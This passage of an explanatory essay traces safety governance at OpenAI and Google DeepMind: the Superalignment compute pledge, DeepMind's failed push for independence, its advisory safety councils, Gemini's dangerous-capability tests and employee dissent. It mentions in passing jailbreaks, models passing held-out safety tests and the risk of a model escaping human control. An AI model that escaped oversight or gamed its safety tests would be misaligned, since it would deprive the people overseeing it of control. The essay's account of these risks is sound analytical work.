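Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. In Kahn's account, they neither denied nor explained the shortage. They wanted to put more emphasis on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing, and less on working out in theory how to make much more powerful ones safe. One argument for this is that researchers can learn a lot from a system they can test. But Leike had told Wiblin that he wanted to solve the problem well before anyone needed the solution, which was the team's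 purpose.

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. Hilton had counted 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI in August 2022. The two groups are not quite the same, and some people had left by May, but there is little sign that the announcement led to a much larger alignment staff.

Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it was moving the researchers into its wider research division rather than keeping them isolated. Researchers who sit beside the people training new models may find it easier to get their methods into those models, but harder to protect work that has no use for years. With the team gone, there was also no obvious person or group left to insist on the promised 20%.

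Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance staff in April, said some former members continued similar work on other teams. But he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 people working on AGI safety across the company, only about 16 remained by August. Those who left included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills, who led the papers on weak supervisors, book summaries and explaining neurons. Kokotajlo had become a public critic of OpenAI and was guessing at most people's reasons for leaving, but the names of those who left were easy to check.

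### A broader promise

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The *Letter to OpenAI* from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz asked what steps the company was taking to reach 20% and, if it did not intend to, what percentage safety research was getting. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Because he said yes, he did not have to state the current percentage.

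Altman posted that OpenAI had committed the 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, which is only partly right. OpenAI had expected several teams to share the computing power but had promised it for aligning superintelligence. The same announcement described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI could count the chips it used to stop ChatGPT from helping fraudsters, which is worthwhile work that it needed to do anyway to sell the product.

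Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell, whose AGI Readiness team closed a few months after Superalignment, testified that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work. Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony includes no figure for the computing power that Superalignment received. It also dates Superalignment's closure to the end of 2024, about seven months too late.

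The Musk v. Altman trial was unlikely to give a full account of how much computing power the Superalignment team received, because Musk did not need to prove it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

On the most generous reading of the pledge, OpenAI has until July 2027 to use the promised computing power. If its supply has grown at least as fast as in the example, a fifth of what it had secured by 2023 is now a small part of its total, and it could meet the pledge as worded without giving up much. But the Superalignment team needed the chips in 2023 and 2024, when it was still trying to find out which of its methods worked.

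## DeepMind's safety work under Google

DeepMind's safety researchers had no public promise of computing power like OpenAI's 20%, but they don't seem to have lacked it. Rohin Shah wrote in early 2025, while recruiting for the AGI safety team, that computing power was not limiting any of the team's projects. He thought a modest percentage increase in people would help about ten times as much as the same increase in computing power. The bigger question was how much DeepMind's safety staff, or even its founders, could decide under Google's ownership.

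### The attempt to win independence

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control from the start. 9to5Google, citing The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the 2014 sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. The board's membership was secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

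This was a remarkable power on paper, but it covered only AGI, so the board would have had no say over an ordinary chatbot. Someone would also have had to decide whether a system counted as AGI, a difficulty OpenAI's Charter shared. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote in 2026 that DeepMind's ethics board held one informal meeting in 2015 and that the company then effectively abandoned the board.

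DeepMind's senior managers also spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders had suggested a structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control the kind of powerful AI they were researching (The Verge Today repeats the *Journal*'s account). Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) guessed that Google wanted to keep control of the technology, which is plausible because Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI the key to the company's future.

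DeepMind had little to bargain with, because even with legal independence it would still have needed Google's money and computers. OpenAI's experience suggests that this kind of dependence matters a lot. Its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but could not keep him out for even a week. The talks are good evidence that DeepMind's leaders wanted a check on Google, but it is much less clear that a new legal structure would have provided one.

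Hassabis has since said, in a remark Kirsch quoted, that "safety isn't about governance structures." He described putting the energy he had spent on negotiating into "creating real trust" instead. Trust may well have helped him more with Pichai than a contract would have, but outsiders can't inspect it, and it may not survive a change of chief executive.

### Internal review

DeepMind also had its own review bodies. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, its "longstanding" Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair it. Google DeepMind (2025) described a second body, the AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. It is led by Shane Legg, a co-founder who has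 long worried about AGI.

Both councils consist of people inside the company, and Google DeepMind says they mostly advise and make recommendations. Google can also change the principles that the first council applies, as it did in 2025 when it dropped the 2018 exclusions for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The council can catch a team that carelessly breaks the principles, but it can do little if Google's leaders decide to change them.

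### ChatGPT and the merger with Google Brain

Google had been fairly cautious about chatbots. According to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*, Alphabet chairman John Hennessy said Google had been "hesitant" to release its chatbot Bard because it feared the product was immature. DeepMind had likewise not released Sparrow. But Google released Bard in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and Altman soon accused Google of taking more risks to meet product deadlines.

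About five months after ChatGPT's success, Hassabis told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime," and added that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's 2026 history *The Infinity Machine*, quotes these remarks and Mallaby's conclusion that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT.

Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. His book is therefore a good source for Hassabis's views, but probably a weaker one for those of DeepMind's junior safety researchers. Mallaby repeated what he called the classic criticism of Hassabis, that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby told Axios that this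 was normal for a successful founder (*How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026).

On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Alba and Love (2023) called this the company's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI, and quoted Pichai saying it would "significantly accelerate our progress". When it published Hassabis's message to employees, Google DeepMind (2023) said the changes would also help it develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly". Hassabis headed the combined unit. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became chief scientist and was to lead its most important technical projects. Pichai, quoted by The Next Web, described the first as "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini.

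Google also formed a scientific board to oversee the new unit's research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). It's unclear whether the board had a role in safety. In October 2023 Google DeepMind described its safety practices for the UK's AI Safety Summit, and AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)* lists a Responsible AI Council, red teaming and evaluations among them. But AGORA's summary is machine-generated and no editor had checked it, so it is weak evidence for the council's name or when Google set it up.

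The safety teams kept growing after the merger. Before it, their researchers could study grid games and causal diagrams without affecting product launches. Afterward, they belonged to the unit that built Google's main AI product. They had a better chance of getting their methods into something people used, but their work was also subject to the unit's product deadlines.

### How Google assessed the first Gemini models

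Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023. Its technical report described two sets of internal safety tests. Developers ran the first while improving the model. A group outside the development team ran the second, using data the developers had not seen, so that they couldn't train the model to pass. The second set included tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

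Google released the two smaller versions of Gemini straight away but held back the largest, Ultra, until February 2024. It said it was still completing safety checks, including red teaming by outsiders, and refining the model. The delay is some evidence that safety work could affect the schedule, though nobody outside Google can tell how much of the two months was for safety rather than for finishing the product.

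When the first Gemini models came into use, Google had not yet published its framework for dangerous capabilities, so there was no public rule about which test results would stop a release. Outsiders could not see how DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests worked until March 2024, when its researchers published a paper on them. The researchers found no strong dangerous abilities in the Gemini models they tested.

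### A more receptive company

Shah has given the fullest public account of how much influence the safety researchers had. In a June 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he said he led one of the two safety teams and spent much of his time on outreach within DeepMind. He wanted alignment to become part of how the company thought about all its main priorities, which implies that it wasn't yet.

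ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made this easier. Some of Shah's colleagues had seen DeepMind mainly as a place to do interesting machine learning, and were starting to feel that it might build AGI fairly soon. They had become a little more willing to listen to arguments about risk. Anxious employees asked in the safety teams' chat channels what anyone was going to do about it. Shah warned that he probably saw more of the anxiety than the excitement, because the worried people were the ones who came to him.

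DeepMind also had a commercial reason to listen to its safety researchers. Shah said it already had the capabilities for many useful products, and the bottleneck was now getting models to do good things and not bad things. This included more than alignment, and he also saw more interest in work on fairness, privacy and disinformation.

He later described a survey that DeepMind used to run among its researchers, which asked what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. If that is right, these improvements did more to persuade them than the safety teams' papers did.

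Shah expected to do the most good by advising an AI company, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems. He thought a company could easily choose a worse and more expensive method only because it hadn't asked the right people. This is a fairly modest form of influence, and it depends on the company wanting the advice.

### Advice without a veto

In December 2025 80,000 Hours interviewed Shah again. Listeners most often asked whether his team could veto the training or release of a dangerous AGI. "Our role is advisory," he said. If he thought something was wrong, he would tell his manager, Anca Dragan, and if she agreed, she could recommend against a launch. But if Pichai disagreed, his decision would stand. A member of the team had told an outsider much the same in 2022, so the researchers do not seem to have lost a veto in the merger.

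Shah objected to the question because it assumed that safety staff and the company were opponents. He saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information. He pointed out that Dragan had started as head of safety and now jointly led the later stages of Gemini's training, which gave her considerable influence. Her role combined safety with products, as Mira Murati's did at OpenAI, and carried the same potential conflict.

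Shah is comfortable with this arrangement, probably in part because he thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, and expects researchers to see many of the problems coming. Someone who thought the next model had a serious chance of escaping human control would find an advisory role much less reassuring.

Shah thought the harder part of the job was putting safety measures into practice. Google has to produce one set of model weights that follows instructions, answers quickly, speaks many languages, behaves safely and meets perhaps a hundred requirements in all. A change that improves safety can make something unrelated worse. As an invented example, suppose a change has a 1% chance of damaging each of 100 other qualities, independently. The chance that it damages at least one is:

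1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A safety researcher who proposes such a change must therefore do a lot of testing just to show that it is harmless. Shah gave the example of new training data, which can solve the intended problem but be unusable because it makes the model worse at something else. Filters outside the model are easier to change, but they can't fix everything. Methods that need several teams to cooperate are even harder to introduce.

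As a result, Google can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah advised outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic" rather than hostile, although he believed Google DeepMind did care. He wanted anyone with a proposal to explain exactly what the company should do and why it wouldn't harm anything else. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarised the problem as "implementation, not ideas". Over the previous year or two, the team had begun to need more people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper.

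This explanation is convincing because it fits the alignment tax that OpenAI had found in InstructGPT. But it is also convenient for a company, because almost any delay in safety work can be blamed on complexity. One way to test it would be to compare how long Google takes to adopt a safety measure with how long it takes to adopt an equally complicated feature that customers want.

Shah said that DeepMind "hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks" that researchers outside Google took, for a time, as a sign that companies were bad at aligning their models. He explained that models were not yet capable enough for the misuse to worry DeepMind much. He was describing a period a year or two before the interview, around the time of the first Gemini models. OpenAI evidently had different priorities, since it put a lot of work into getting GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests in 2022 and 2023.

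Deadlines also limited the safety tests. Shah said his team could ask for more time before a launch, but not an unlimited amount. DeepMind therefore set its warning thresholds well below the level it considered dangerous, so that a recent test of an earlier model could clear a new one. This works if abilities grow fairly smoothly, as Shah believes they do. He made an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which small changes in training can alter. So Google checks before every launch whether a model will, for example, help write a suicide note, and he said it won't launch a model that does badly enough on these checks.

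### Critics and former staff

Far less has become public about DeepMind than about OpenAI. No trial has made its executives testify about their safety reviews, and its leaders have not had a public fight like the one over Altman's dismissal. Google also makes fewer promises. Shah called it "very paranoid" about commitments and noted critics' complaint that its first framework for dangerous capabilities never used the word "commit". He thinks this caution makes Google's statements more trustworthy than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. He may be right, but the caution also leaves outsiders with fewer promises to check. The lack of leaks doesn't show that DeepMind's researchers are content, since unhappy ones may also keep quiet or leave without giving a reason.

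After the release of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz accused Google DeepMind of leaving inconvenient information out of its safety report. One of his objections was that the report gave no figures for a test that had been important in ruling out dangerous hacking ability. Shah replied that the test was good enough to support the decision, but that his team was still improving it and didn't want to publish details that would soon change. Wiblin suggested that a cynic would find this very convenient. Shah preferred to let outside auditors see the tests, because he thought a score alone would tell readers very little. That seems right, but until auditors have such access, the public has to rely on the company's own account.

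The most detailed complaint from a former employee is about a military contract. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, resigned in 2026 after Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for any lawful purpose. He had organised a petition asking Dean to fight for restrictions, which more than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed. He also wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send his proposal to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they did nothing before Google signed. Hassabis has said the company's principles have not changed, though in 2018 he pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

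Turner took part in the events he described, and he gave names and numbers that others could dispute if they were wrong. His account is good evidence that a large group of employees could fail to change a decision that mattered to Google's leaders. It is weaker evidence about the alignment teams' influence over Gemini, because their advice there is more technical and can also improve the product.
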